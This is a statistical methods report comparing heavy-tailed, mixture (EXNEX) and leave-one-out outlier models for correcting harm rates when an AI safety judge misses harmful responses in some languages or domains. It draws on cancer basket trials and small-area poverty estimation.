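Heavy-tailed random effects also lower the sensitivity estimate when the judge fails completely. If the judge had missed all ten harmful responses, the normal model would still estimate a sensitivity of 0.74, while the posterior average would be about 0.10 under the t and 0.02 under the Cauchy. At 0.02, J is zero, so the correction cannot produce a harm rate. That result is awkward to report, but it describes the evidence better than 0.74 does.

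### Simulations and replicated experiments

Two recent papers compare normal and heavy-tailed shrinkage on many estimates at once. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, studies product experiments, in which a company keeps the changes that appear to work. The estimated effects of these changes tend to be too high, because some appeared to work partly by luck. Shrinkage corrects this if the true effects are normally distributed.

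Mudd and colleagues also simulated effects from Student's t distributions but still used a normal model to shrink the estimates. The normal model did worse as the tails grew heavier, and with the heaviest tails it did worse than no shrinkage. Their method did better than no shrinkage at every tail weight they tried. These comparisons cover only experiments that passed the selection threshold, where large effects are over-represented, so they are weak evidence about average error over all experiments.

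Their method approximates heavy-tailed shrinkage by giving each domain, in this report's notation, the variance [(y − μ)² + τ²]/4 in place of τ². The farther a domain's raw estimate y is from the average μ, the weaker its shrinkage. For the failing domain, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.42 and a harm rate of 7.1%. When y equals μ, the variance is only τ²/4, so the formula shrinks domains near the average more strongly than the normal model does.

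Mudd and colleagues then compared estimates from 167 real experiments with the results the company got when it repeated the experiments on new samples. The average absolute difference, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with normal shrinkage and 1.012 with their method. Normal shrinkage improved the estimates on average, even though it shrank the largest effects too much.

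Bhadra and Polson simulated 49 areas with known sampling variances between 0.2 and 2. They compared the horseshoe with a normal random effects model under three patterns of true effects, and the results show when heavy tails help and when they do harm.

| True effects | Raw estimates | Normal | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six areas with effects of 3.5 to 5, the rest zero | 0.991 | 0.657 | 0.418 |
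| Smooth variation across the map | 1.014 | 0.312 | 0.357 |
| Independent normal effects | 1.014 | 0.382 | 0.439 |

The figures are mean squared errors. In the first pattern, the horseshoe's 95% intervals were also shorter and contained the true value 97% of the time. But when the effects were normally distributed, its intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time, compared with 94% for the normal model.

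The second pattern matters for languages because the leniency Zhou and colleagues measured is closer to smooth variation than to a few isolated failures. Bhadra and Polson also tested the methods on lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish districts, where risk varies gradually across the map. When they predicted each district's rate from the others, the horseshoe had a squared error of 0.83, slightly worse than predicting the overall mean (0.81). The normal model had an error of 0.67, and a model that shared information between neighbouring districts had an error of 0.42. If the judge's accuracy follows a known trend, modelling that trend is likely to help more than using heavier tails.

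### Outlying effects and outlying errors

Medical researchers also use the t distribution when they combine studies, but often to keep an outlying study from distorting the average rather than to estimate that study's own effect accurately. An analyst who applies such a model to AI judges may still understate the harm rate in the failing domain.

Baker and Jackson found that the t-distribution performed best among several alternatives to normal random effects. In the model that Wang and colleagues credit to them, only the true effects have heavy tails. Wang and colleagues instead give each study one weight, g, which divides both the variance of its true effect and its sampling variance. This makes the calculation much simpler and gives an outlying study less influence on the average. However, g cancels out of the shrinkage formula, so the study's own estimate still moves towards the average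 by the same fraction as under the normal model. In the example, the estimate of the failing domain's sensitivity would still be 0.81.

Heavy tails in the sampling error alone make the understatement worse. Koenker and Gu show that they shrink extreme estimates more, because the model then treats those estimates as noise. That is sensible for faulty measurements, such as calibration labels entered in the wrong column. For a failing judge, the heavy tails have to be in the distribution of the domains' true accuracies, with ordinary binomial or normal sampling error.

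Protecting the average is still useful because every domain's estimate shrinks towards it. Wang and colleagues show that the share of arbitrarily extreme studies their model can tolerate is at most 1/(ν + 1), or 20% when ν, the degrees of freedom, is 4. Above that share, the outliers can shift the average by any amount.

Tests of heavy tails in medical test accuracy have also concentrated on the average. Bedada, Fordjour and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bootstrap Methods for Meta-Analyses of Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies*, describe the standard model, which adds a correlation between sensitivity and specificity to the normal model used here. They simulated data in which the true distribution was normal, Student's t or Laplace (which has exponential tails) and found similar results for all three. Those results concern sensitivity and specificity pooled over all studies, so they don't show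 that the choice of distribution is unimportant for the failing domain's own estimate, which can be badly wrong while the pooled figure is nearly right.

Heavy tails do not guarantee weaker shrinkage in models where nearby data points inform one another. Wauthier and Jordan (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Processes for Selective Shrinkage*, used heavy tails to shrink isolated points more strongly than the corresponding normal model would. These points were unusual in their location, not in their measured value. This matters for an evaluator who arranges languages by similarity and uses data from neighbouring languages to inform each estimate, because a language with no close relatives in the data would be an isolated point.

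### Moderate failures and small samples

The mathematical guarantee for heavy tails covers only extreme outliers. Bhadra and Polson prove that the pull approaches zero as the raw estimate moves further away, but this does not establish how strong the pull is on a domain at a moderate distance. When they varied the size of the six exceptional effects, the horseshoe had no advantage over the neighbour-based model at size 1. At size 6, the neighbour-based model's error was 2.5 times as large as the horseshoe's. The horseshoe's error was highest at size 4, where an effect is large but not yet obvious.

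A moderately poor judge falls in that difficult range. Suppose the true sensitivity in the tenth domain is 0.60 and the judge catches six of ten harmful responses. The estimated sensitivity is 0.85 under the normal, 0.80 under the t and 0.73 under the Cauchy. With a true harm rate of 10%, the corrected rates are 7.0%, 7.4% and 8.1%. Heavy tails correct little of the error because six catches out of ten are not very surprising from a working judge. If sensitivity is 0.90 in all nine working domains, the chance that at least one of them shows six or fewer catches is about 11%. Such a domain would be in Munson's position, and pulling its estimate towards the average would be right.

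Scarce labels have the same effect, since the pull toward the average is proportional to the sampling variance even for domains far from it. If people have labelled only three harmful responses in the failing domain and the judge caught one, the estimated sensitivity is 0.87 under the normal, 0.84 under the t and 0.71 under the Cauchy. The corrected harm rate is between 3.3% and 4.0% in all three. Changing the distribution cannot make up for a sample too small to reveal the failure.

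### Choosing the weight of the tails

The t and the Cauchy give very different answers in the example, so the choice of ν matters, but ten domains provide little evidence for choosing it. The only evidence about the tails is the one failing domain, which either heavy tails or a wide normal can explain. If the judge catches nine of ten harmful responses in each working domain and three of ten in the failing one, these counts are only about 1.6 times as probable under the Cauchy as under either the t with 4 degrees of freedom or a normal with a mean of 1.89 and a spread of 1. Yet the failing domain's estimated sensitivity is 0.39 under the Cauchy, 0.55 under the t and 0.51 under the normal.

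Koenker and Gu write that the choice of such settings "remains a delicate issue". Bedada and colleagues reanalyse six studies of a heart ultrasound test, with an average of 17 diseased patients each, as a case where any distributional assumption is hard to justify. Bhadra and Polson warn that estimating the horseshoe's common scale τ directly from the data can give zero, which pools every area completely, so they recommend giving τ a half-Cauchy prior when there are few areas.

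In practice, the analyst has to fix ν in advance or give it a prior that will largely determine the answer. Earlier measurements of judges are a better basis for that choice than the ten domains under study. If the location and scale are set to the mean and spread of the nine languages that the larger Qwen3Guard handles better, the probability that two or more of 11 languages would be as far below the centre as Arabic is about 0.02% under the t with 4 degrees of freedom and about 11% under the Cauchy. Very heavy tails therefore fit Sabadin and colleagues' data better, although 11 languages and one model are too few to support a general rule. The two failures could also mean that the failing domains form a separate group, which a two-component model would describe more directly.

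### Implausibly good domains

Student's t, the Cauchy and the horseshoe are all symmetric, so they give an exceptionally good judge the same probability as a failing one. The Cauchy in the example puts about 4% each on sensitivities below 0.30 and above 0.995. Few evaluators would expect the judge to be that good in one domain out of 24.

A heavy upper tail does little damage to the sensitivity estimate because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. An evaluator who used 1 where the true value was 0.90 would lower the reported harm rate by only about a tenth of its value. Overestimating specificity is more serious when harm is rare. With a true harm rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the judge flags 2.9% of responses. An evaluator who took the specificity to be 1 would count every false alarm as harm and report a harm rate of 3.2%. Safe responses are usually plentiful, so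 the domain's own labels should prevent an error that large, but a very heavy upper tail removes some of the protection that pooling would otherwise give.

If the judge catches all ten harmful responses in a domain, the data place no upper limit on the log-odds of detection. Under a Cauchy distribution, the upper tail is then heavy enough to make the posterior mean of the log-odds infinite, so the analyst has to average the sensitivity itself or report the median.

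A skewed distribution could allow more for unusually bad domains than for unusually good ones. Bedada and colleagues describe one such model, published by Negeri and Beyene in 2020, that replaces the normal distribution of true accuracies with a skew-normal one. In 44 studies of ultrasound for stomach cancer, Negeri and Beyene had found that the log-odds of specificity had a longer tail on the low side, while those of sensitivity were roughly normal. But a skew-normal distribution's longer tail still falls off as fast as a normal one's, so far enough out the pull again grows with distance. A skewed version of Student's t would avoid that, but it would add a parameter that can't be determined from ten domains.

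## Mixture random effects

Heavy-tailed random effects model a failing judge as an extreme case of ordinary variation between domains. The larger Qwen3Guard's results look more like two kinds of language, which an analyst can model with mixture random effects. Each domain either belongs to the common distribution, and is exchangeable with the others in it, or stands apart, with its accuracy drawn from a separate and much wider distribution. The analyst sets a prior probability that any one domain stands apart, without having to know which ones do. The labels then raise or lower that probability for each domain.

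### The probability that a domain stands apart

Let q be the prior probability that a domain stands apart, and let the separate distribution have mean η and standard deviation σ. The model for the log-odds θ of the judge's sensitivity is

θ ∼ (1 − q)·Normal(μ, τ²) + q·Normal(η, σ²).

As before, y is the estimate from the domain's own labels and s² its sampling variance. Write N(y; a, b) for the height at y of a normal density with mean a and variance b. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability that the domain stands apart is

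r = q·N(y; η, σ² + s²) / [ q·N(y; η, σ² + s²) + (1 − q)·N(y; μ, τ² + s²) ].

The formula compares how well each distribution predicted the domain's own estimate, after allowing for sampling noise, and weights the two by their prior probabilities. *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) points out that the data still update q even though the analyst fixes it.

For the failing domain, keep μ = 2.197 and τ = 0.4, and set q = 0.1, η = 0 and σ = 2. The separate distribution is then centred on a sensitivity of 0.50, and 95% of it lies between 0.02 and 0.98. The judge caught three of ten harmful responses, so y = −0.847 and s² = 0.476. The density at y is 0.174 under the separate distribution and 0.00034 under the common one, a ratio of about 500 to 1. Therefore

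r = 0.1 × 0.174 / (0.1 × 0.174 + 0.9 × 0.00034) = 0.98.

Each distribution also gives a shrunken estimate, by the same formula as in ordinary pooling. The common distribution gives 1.43 on the log-odds scale, as before. The separate one gives −0.76, because its large spread leaves 89% of the weight on the domain's own labels. Averaging the two with weights of 2% and 98% gives −0.72, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.33. The corrected harm rate is 9.1%, compared with 3.6% under ordinary pooling and a true rate of 10%. Its 95% interval, which accounts only for uncertainty in the sensitivity, is 4.2% to 29%. With exact binomial probabilities, r is 99% and the corrected harm rate is 9.7%.

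The mixture makes sensitivity estimates only slightly less precise in domains where the judge works. In a domain where the judge caught nine of ten harmful responses, the probability that the domain stands apart from the others drops from 10% to 3%. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 under ordinary pooling.

### Two peaks when labels are few

Suppose people have labelled only three harmful responses in the failing domain and the judge caught one. Those labels are only 6.5 times as likely if the domain stands apart from the others as if it doesn't, so the probability that it stands apart rises from 10% to 42%. The posterior distribution of the judge's sensitivity in that domain has two peaks, one for each explanation of the labels.

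| Explanation | Probability | Estimated sensitivity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain belongs with the others | 58% | 0.87 | 3.3% |
| The domain stands apart | 42% | 0.38 | 7.9% |
| Average of the two on the log-odds scale | | 0.71 | 4.1% |

The average in the last row describes neither possibility well. A sensitivity of 0.71 is almost at the lowest point between the peaks, and there is only about a 4% probability that the true value is within five points of it. Averaging on the sensitivity scale instead gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a harm rate of 4.3%, which has the same problem.

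A developer who requires harm below 5% would read 4.1% as a pass, but the same posterior gives about a one-in-three chance that the rate is above 5%. Reporting the two explanations with their probabilities lets the developer see that risk. It also lets the evaluator see that a few more labelled harmful responses would probably show which one is correct. The overall 95% interval, 3.1% to 33%, reflects the uncertainty but doesn't show that most of the probability is in two separate ranges.

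Averaging does no such harm with three catches out of ten, because one explanation has nearly all the probability.

### Comparison with heavy tails

The next table compares the mixture with the two heavy-tailed distributions on the same invented domains. The true harm rate is 10% in all three harm-rate columns, and the judge's true sensitivity is 0.30, 0.60 and 0.30, respectively.

| Random effects | Harm rate, 3 of 10 caught | Harm rate, 6 of 10 caught | Harm rate, 1 of 3 caught | Sensitivity interval, working domain |
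|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 5.3% | 7.4% | 3.4% | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Cauchy | 7.7% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Mixture | 9.1% | 7.8% | 4.1% | 0.80 to 0.95 |

The mixture does best on the clear failure and also keeps the narrowest interval in the working domain. Its separate distribution is nearly flat around the failing domain's estimate, so it pulls that estimate only slightly, towards a sensitivity of 0.50. The Cauchy density rises steadily from a failing judge to a working one, so it keeps pulling the estimate upwards. The mixture's advantage doesn't come from making failure more probable beforehand, since it gives a sensitivity of 0.30 or lower a prior probability of about one in 30, slightly less than the Cauchy's one in 24.

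Centring the separate distribution at 0.50 also makes implausibly good judges much less likely than they are under the Cauchy. The mixture puts about 0.04% of its probability on sensitivities above 0.995, compared with 4% for the Cauchy.

The mixture has no advantage when the judge fails only moderately. If the judge catches six of ten harmful cases, the probability that the domain stands apart from the others is 39%, so the estimate is again an average over two explanations, and the Cauchy gives a harm rate slightly closer to the truth. The comparison is also biased in the mixture's favor, because its prior probability of 10% matches the example, where one domain in ten fails.

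### Evidence from cancer trials

Medical statisticians have tested this method mostly on basket trials, which give one drug to patients with several types of tumour that share a genetic alteration. Each tumour type is a "basket" with few patients, and the trial estimates its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink enough to count as a response. Borrowing information across tumour types makes sense if the shared alteration determines whether the drug works, but a type where the drug fails poses the same problem as a domain where the judge fails.

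Neuenschwander, Wandel, Roychoudhury and Bailey proposed the mixture for these trials in 2016 under the name EXNEX, for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) sets out its usual form. The common distribution is the ordinary hierarchical model, with its mean and spread estimated from the data. Each basket also has its own normal distribution, which the statistician fixes in advance.

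In *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020) compared EXNEX with the ordinary hierarchical model and with separate analyses. They simulated six tumour types with up to 24 patients each. The response rate was 40% where the drug worked and 20% where it didn't. They set each method's threshold for declaring success so that false positives occurred in about 10% of cases when the drug worked in no tumour type. Power is the chance of detecting the effect in a type where the drug works.

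| Types where the drug works | Measure | Separate analyses | Hierarchical model | EXNEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of six | Power | 82% | 97% | 94% |
| | False positives | 10% | 63% | 34% |
| Three of six | Power | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| | False positives | 10% | 36% | 23% |
| One of six | Power | 82% | 71% | 79% |
| | False positives | 10% | 19% | 14% |

The case where the drug works in five types and fails in the sixth is closest to the AI-judge problem. The hierarchical model produced a false positive for the sixth type in 63% of simulated trials. EXNEX roughly halved that rate and reduced power by only three percentage points. It also classified all six types correctly in 46% of trials, compared with 26% for the hierarchical model and 32% for separate analyses.

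A false-positive rate of 34% is still more than three times the intended rate, because the sixth type was not very different from the others. On the log-odds scale, response rates of 20% and 40% are about 1.0 apart, or about 1.9 standard errors with 24 patients. The failing domain in the example is 4.4 standard errors from the average, so EXNEX's task was closer to handling the judge that catches six of ten.

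Jin and colleagues did better with their own model, which borrows more information between tumour types with similar results. It reduced the false positive rate in the sixth type to 26%, with power of about 91%.

Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, found almost no benefit from the mixture. They simulated five baskets with 100 patients in total and tuned every method to maximize the average number of correct decisions across six patterns of response rates. EXNEX correctly classified an average of 4.09 to 4.17 of the five baskets, depending on how the patients were divided, and the hierarchical model was within 0.01 of these results. They attribute the similarity partly to the prior probability of belonging to the common distribution, which the tuning had set to 0.8 or 0.9.

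None of the six patterns contained a lone failing basket, so their result doesn't show that the mixture fails to protect one. When a single basket differed from the rest, the drug always worked in that basket and failed in the others. Tuning on an average over those patterns therefore didn't favor settings that catch the opposite case. Their separate distributions were also extremely wide, with a standard deviation of 100 on the log-odds scale, which can undo the protection.

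### The prior probability and the separate distribution

A wide separate distribution assumes little about a failing domain, but it spreads its probability so thinly that no particular result has a high density. Its density at the failing domain's estimate is 0.174 when σ = 2 but only 0.004 when σ = 100, which makes the common distribution a plausible alternative again even though it fits badly. The table keeps the prior probability at 10% and changes only the separate distribution.

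| Separate distribution (log-odds) | 3 of 10 caught: probability apart | Harm rate | 1 of 3 caught: probability apart | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, σ = 1 | 99% | 8.1% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Mean 0, σ = 2 | 98% | 9.1% | 42% | 4.1% |
| Mean 0, σ = 10 | 93% | 8.8% | 15% | 3.5% |
| Mean 0, σ = 100 | 56% | 5.4% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Mean 2.197, σ = 2 | 96% | 7.5% | 26% | 3.5% |

With σ = 100, the harm rate for three catches out of ten is almost as low as under the t distribution. Neuenschwander and colleagues avoided this by giving the separate distribution about as much information as a single observation. For a plausible guess ρ at the rate, as Daniells and colleagues report, their rule is

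η = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), σ² = 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ).

A guess of 0.5 gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, exactly the values in the worked example.

The last row of the table centres the separate distribution on the working domains. That wastes half its probability on judges that are better than average and pulls a failing domain's estimate back towards the others. An evaluator worried about failures has good reason to centre it lower.

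The prior probability q has little effect when the labels are clear but a large effect when there are few of them. The next table again uses a mean of 0 and σ = 2.

| Prior probability of standing apart | Harm rate, 3 of 10 caught | Harm rate, 1 of 3 caught | Sensitivity interval, working domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.1% | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 50% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 0.63 to 0.96 |

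Daniells and colleagues note that statisticians usually know little about exchangeability before a trial, and that the suggested default is to give it a prior probability of 50%. For AI judges, that default would better protect a domain with three labelled harmful responses, but it would also lose much of the benefit of pooling in every domain where the judge works.

Putting a distribution on q doesn't avoid the choice if each domain has its own q. Daniells and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Neuenschwander and others that only the mean of that distribution affects the results. Because the model is linear in q, averaging (1 − q)·A + q·B over possible values of q gives the same answer as inserting the average q. A distribution with a mean of 10% therefore has the same effect as fixing q at 10%.

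If all domains share one unknown q, it can be estimated from the data, but ten domains provide little information. Suppose the judge catches nine of ten harmful responses in each working domain and three of ten in the failing one, and every value of q is equally probable beforehand. With the other settings fixed, the posterior mean for q is about 24%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 60%. Earlier measurements are a better guide, as they are for the weight of the tails. The larger Qwen3Guard failed in two of 11 languages, which suggests a q nearer 20% than 1% for a similar set of languages, though not for code or slang.

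### Poverty rates in American counties

With thousands of groups, an analyst can estimate the share that differs from the rest. Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal (2018), in *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model*, did so for poverty rates in 3,141 US counties. The Fay–Herriot model is the standard way to estimate such rates for small areas. It predicts each area's rate from other data, here the share of people receiving food stamps, and assumes that the true rates are normally distributed around the predictions. It then shrinks each area's survey result towards its prediction.

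Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the single normal distribution with two that have the same centre but different spreads. They estimated that about 7% of counties came from the wider distribution, which had a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the narrower one. The standard model used a single standard deviation of 3.0 for both groups.

Estimating the share of unusual counties was easier than identifying them. Only 40 counties, or 1.3%, had a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the wider distribution. An evaluator could likewise have good evidence that a judge fails in some domains without knowing which ones.

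In simulations with 100 areas, Chakraborty and colleagues drew a fifth of the true effects from a distribution five times as wide as the rest. The mixture lowered the mean squared error from 1.26 to 0.90 in the ordinary areas and from 3.69 to 3.39 in the unusual ones. Most of the benefit went to the ordinary areas because outliers weaken the pooling everywhere in the standard model, as the failing domain did in the example when it helped to set τ. When all the effects came from one normal distribution, the mixture did almost as well as the standard model, with an error of 0.72 compared with 0.71.

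The gain in the unusual areas is small for a known reason. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Bell and Huang's earlier observation that no satisfactory solution exists when an area is a genuine outlier and its own survey estimate is also very noisy. A domain with one catch in three is both an outlier and noisily estimated.

### Sharing specificity but not sensitivity

A domain can differ from the others in sensitivity but not in specificity. The larger Qwen3Guard lost most of its sensitivity in Arabic and romanised Hindi, but its specificity, calculated from Sabadin and colleagues' figures, stayed between 0.69 and 0.80 in all 11 languages. If a single indicator marks a whole domain as an outlier, low sensitivity also stops the domain from borrowing information about specificity, even though its specificity is similar to that of the other domains.

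That loss can be large when harm is rare. Suppose people have labelled 90 safe responses in the failing domain and the judge passed 88 of them. Those labels alone give a 95% interval for specificity of 0.915 to 0.994. With sensitivity held at 0.33, the corrected harm rate would be negative at the lower end of that interval and 13% at the upper end. If the domain's specificity comes from a distribution shared across domains, centred on 0.98 with a spread of 0.4, the interval narrows to 0.960 to 0.990, and the harm rate lies between 2.8% and 12%.

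*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2025) presents a model of a drug's toxicity and efficacy in which each patient group belongs to one of four components: both effects are exchangeable with those of other groups, only toxicity is, only efficacy is, or neither is. Replacing toxicity with specificity and efficacy with sensitivity gives a model for AI judges. The posterior probabilities of the first two components then add up to the probability that a domain's specificity is exchangeable, whether or not its sensitivity is.

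The simulated trials had six groups of 12 to 24 patients. A simpler version with one indicator for both effects had unstable false-positive rates when one effect was similar across groups and the other varied widely. The four-component model kept those rates low. Separate EXNEX models for each effect did about as well as the four-component model, except when both effects varied widely and were strongly correlated. In that case, the four-component model had about 5% more power on average.

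Such a correlation is plausible for AI judges, because general leniency lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. But estimating it takes many domains. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov, 2026), which aims to find the best dose in each patient group, models toxicity and efficacy separately because a full joint model would have too many parameters for the few patients in an early trial. With ten domains, separate mixtures for sensitivity and specificity seem more practical.

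### Several failing domains

With EXNEX, a failing domain can stop borrowing information from the working ones, but failing domains can't borrow from each other. If a judge fails in three languages for the same reason, each language's estimate still depends on its own few labels.

Suppose three languages share an unfamiliar script, and in each the judge caught one of three labelled harmful responses. Analysed separately, each language has a 42% probability of standing apart and a corrected harm rate of about 4.1%. An analyst could instead decide before seeing the labels that the three stand apart together or not at all, and assign a prior probability of 10% to their standing apart. If the spread within such a group is also 0.4, the probability that the group stands apart rises to about 99%, and the corrected harm rate in each language is about 8.3%. The extra information comes from assuming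 that the languages belong together, so the analyst needs a reason for grouping them that doesn't depend on the results.

*Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial* (Geng and Hu, 2020) uses the data to sort tumour types into clusters with similar response rates, without fixing the number of clusters, and then applies the ordinary hierarchical model within each cluster. Geng and Hu simulated ten tumour types with 20 patients each. The table gives the average absolute bias in percentage points.

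| True response rates | Hierarchical model | EXNEX | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five types at 20%, five at 60% | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Three at 10%, three at 40%, four at 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| All ten at 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Clustering worked best with two large, clearly different groups. It had no advantage over EXNEX with three groups, and it was the most biased of the three methods when there were no real groups. Geng and Hu did not test a single type that differed from nine others, so we can infer little from these results about a case where the judge fails in only one domain.

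They also reanalysed a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib in 84 patients with six kinds of tumour or treatment. The method put anaplastic thyroid cancer, in which two of seven patients had responded, into a cluster with two conditions where the response rate was above 40%. This raised the cancer's estimated response rate from 28.6% to 31.8%, whereas EXNEX lowered it slightly, to 27.5%. Two responses among seven patients are weak evidence for putting the cancer in either cluster, but the second step of the method treats the grouping as known. If the method put a domain where an AI judge fails into the cluster of domains where it works, that domain's estimate would be pulled toward theirs, as in ordinary pooling. The pull could be even stronger because the average spread within that cluster is smaller.

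## Finding the failing domain and reporting its harm rate

Heavy tails and mixtures give a failing domain's labels more influence, but they can't make up for missing labels. The table shows the corrected harm rate in the failing domain as people confirm more harmful responses there. The judge catches 30% of them (one of three in the second row), and the true harm rate is 10%.

| Confirmed harmful responses | Random responses read | Normal | Student's t, ν = 4 | Cauchy | Mixture |
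|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With no labels, the judge's estimated accuracy under every model is roughly its accuracy in the working domains. The models differ mainly in the upper end of the 95% interval for the harm rate, which is 3.6% under the normal, 3.9% under the t, 15% under the mixture and 85% under the Cauchy. These limits reflect only the analyst's assumptions about how badly a judge can fail. The choice of model matters most at around ten labels. By 100, the t, mixture and Cauchy estimates are within half a percentage point of the true harm rate, while the normal estimate is still well below it.

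### Sampling the responses that the judge passed

Checking only the responses that the judge flagged would leave out the harm it missed and give little sign that the judge is failing. In the failing domain, 62.5% of flagged responses are harmful, close to the roughly 60% implied by the pooled estimates (a sensitivity of 0.81 and a harm rate of 3.6%). But 7.4% of the responses that the judge passed are harmful (700 of 9,520), compared with the 0.7% implied by the pooled estimates.

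People can check whether the judge is failing in a domain by reviewing a modest random sample of its unflagged responses. If the judge is failing, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful response among 40, but they would also have a 25% chance if the pooled estimates were right. Among 100, they should find about seven, compared with fewer than one under the pooled estimates. If they treat four or more as a sign of failure, they would detect this failure 94% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

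Measuring the judge's sensitivity precisely requires reading many more responses. The row with 100 confirmed harmful responses includes 70 that the judge missed, and finding those 70 requires reading about 950 unflagged responses.

An evaluator who samples flagged and unflagged responses at different rates also has to weight the results. Suppose people read 48 flagged responses and find 30 harmful, then read 100 unflagged ones and find seven. Dividing 30 by 37 gives a sensitivity of 0.81, the same wrong answer as pooling. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of all responses, here 4.8% flagged and 95.2% unflagged. Caught harm is 0.048 × 30/48 = 3.0% of responses and missed harm is 0.952 × 7/100 = 6.7%, so the sensitivity is 3.0/9.7 = 0.31. Adding caught and missed harm also gives the harm rate, 9.7%, without the correction formula.

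For numerical scores, Morandi also requires calibration items to come from the same distribution as the items to be corrected. Over-sampling one end of the judge's scale biases the fitted slope.

Ranking the responses first might reduce how many people need to read. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five responses to each of 5,694 prompts, then trained a model to predict which prompts with no failures so far would produce one in a separate run of 150 responses. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that did so for one language model and 19% for another, compared with the 10% expected by chance. If a ranking concentrated missed harm equally well, people could find 70 missed harmful responses by reading roughly 375 to 510 unflagged ones instead of 950.

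However, an AI judge labelled the failures in that study, and it caught only 76% of the failures in a sample of 200 responses that one of the two authors labelled. A ranking trained on a judge's labels would steer reviewers away from the kinds of harm the judge misses. An evaluator looking for missed harm should therefore train the ranking on human labels and also review a random sample of responses.

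### Checking each domain against the others

Once a domain has some labels, an analyst can test whether it belongs with the other domains. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, leave one group out, fit the model to the others and use it to predict the missing group's result, allowing for sampling noise. They calculate how often such a prediction would be as extreme as the actual result. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) describes node-splitting, a general form of this check that compares what a group's own data imply about a parameter with what the other groups' data imply.

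For the normal model, with μ and τ taken from the other domains, the conflict is

z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²).

In the failing domain this is −3.04/0.80 = −3.8. By exact binomial probabilities, a domain from the common distribution would have three or fewer catches out of ten about one time in 10,000.

Leaving the domain out is essential, because with the mean of 1.89 and spread of 1 that describe all ten domains, z is only −2.3 and the probability rises to about 1%. Marshall and Spiegelhalter found a larger effect in data from the inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Of 143 open-heart operations on children under one at Bristol, 41 ended in death (29%), compared with 11% at the 11 other hospitals. When they predicted Bristol's deaths from the other hospitals alone, the probability of so many was 0.002. It rose to 0.024 when they kept Bristol in the data, and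 to 0.23 when they predicted new deaths from Bristol's own shrunken estimate. A probability of 0.23 would not raise concern, so an analyst who checks a failing judge in that last way may conclude that the model fits.

A prior that favoured a small spread between hospitals strengthened the evidence that Bristol was an outlier, lowering its leave-one-out probability from 0.002 to 0.00001. A small τ distorts the failing domain's estimate the most, but it also makes the conflict easiest to detect if the analyst runs the check.

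The check can't make up for scarce labels, though. When Marshall and Spiegelhalter divided all the counts by ten, leaving Bristol with four deaths in 14 operations, the probability rose to 0.056. The next table applies the check to the three calibration results from earlier examples.

| Calibration result | Chance of a result this low in a working domain | Multiplied by ten domains |
|---|---|---|
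| 3 of 10 caught | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 caught | 2.4% | 24% |
| 1 of 3 caught | 3.4% | 34% |

The last column applies a standard adjustment that Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest, because an analyst who checks many groups will find some extreme results by luck. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) describes having to run one test per group as a clear disadvantage of the method, although the method detected the outlying group in the paper's example. After the adjustment, only the three-of-ten result stands out. With three labels, a domain would stand out only if the judge missed all three, which a judge with a sensitivity of 0.30 does about a third of the time.

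*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) notes that the interpretation of a conflict depends on how it is measured, and that a one-sided measure may suit asymmetric distributions. A one-sided check makes sense for the judge's sensitivity because the main concern is that it misses more harm than expected.

### Influence diagnostics and Morandi's warning level

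Medical statisticians use related checks when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. *Bayesian influence diagnostics and outlier detection for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (Matsushima, Noma and colleagues, 2019) compares several of them on 20 studies that used ultrasound to detect urine flowing back towards the kidneys in children. In one large study, ultrasound caught only 14 of 115 cases, a sensitivity of 0.12 compared with an average of 0.44. Two leave-one-out measures flagged the study. A Bayesian p-value calculated from all 20 studies did not (it was 0.40 for the study's sensitivity), probably partly because the study's own data had helped to fit the model behind it.

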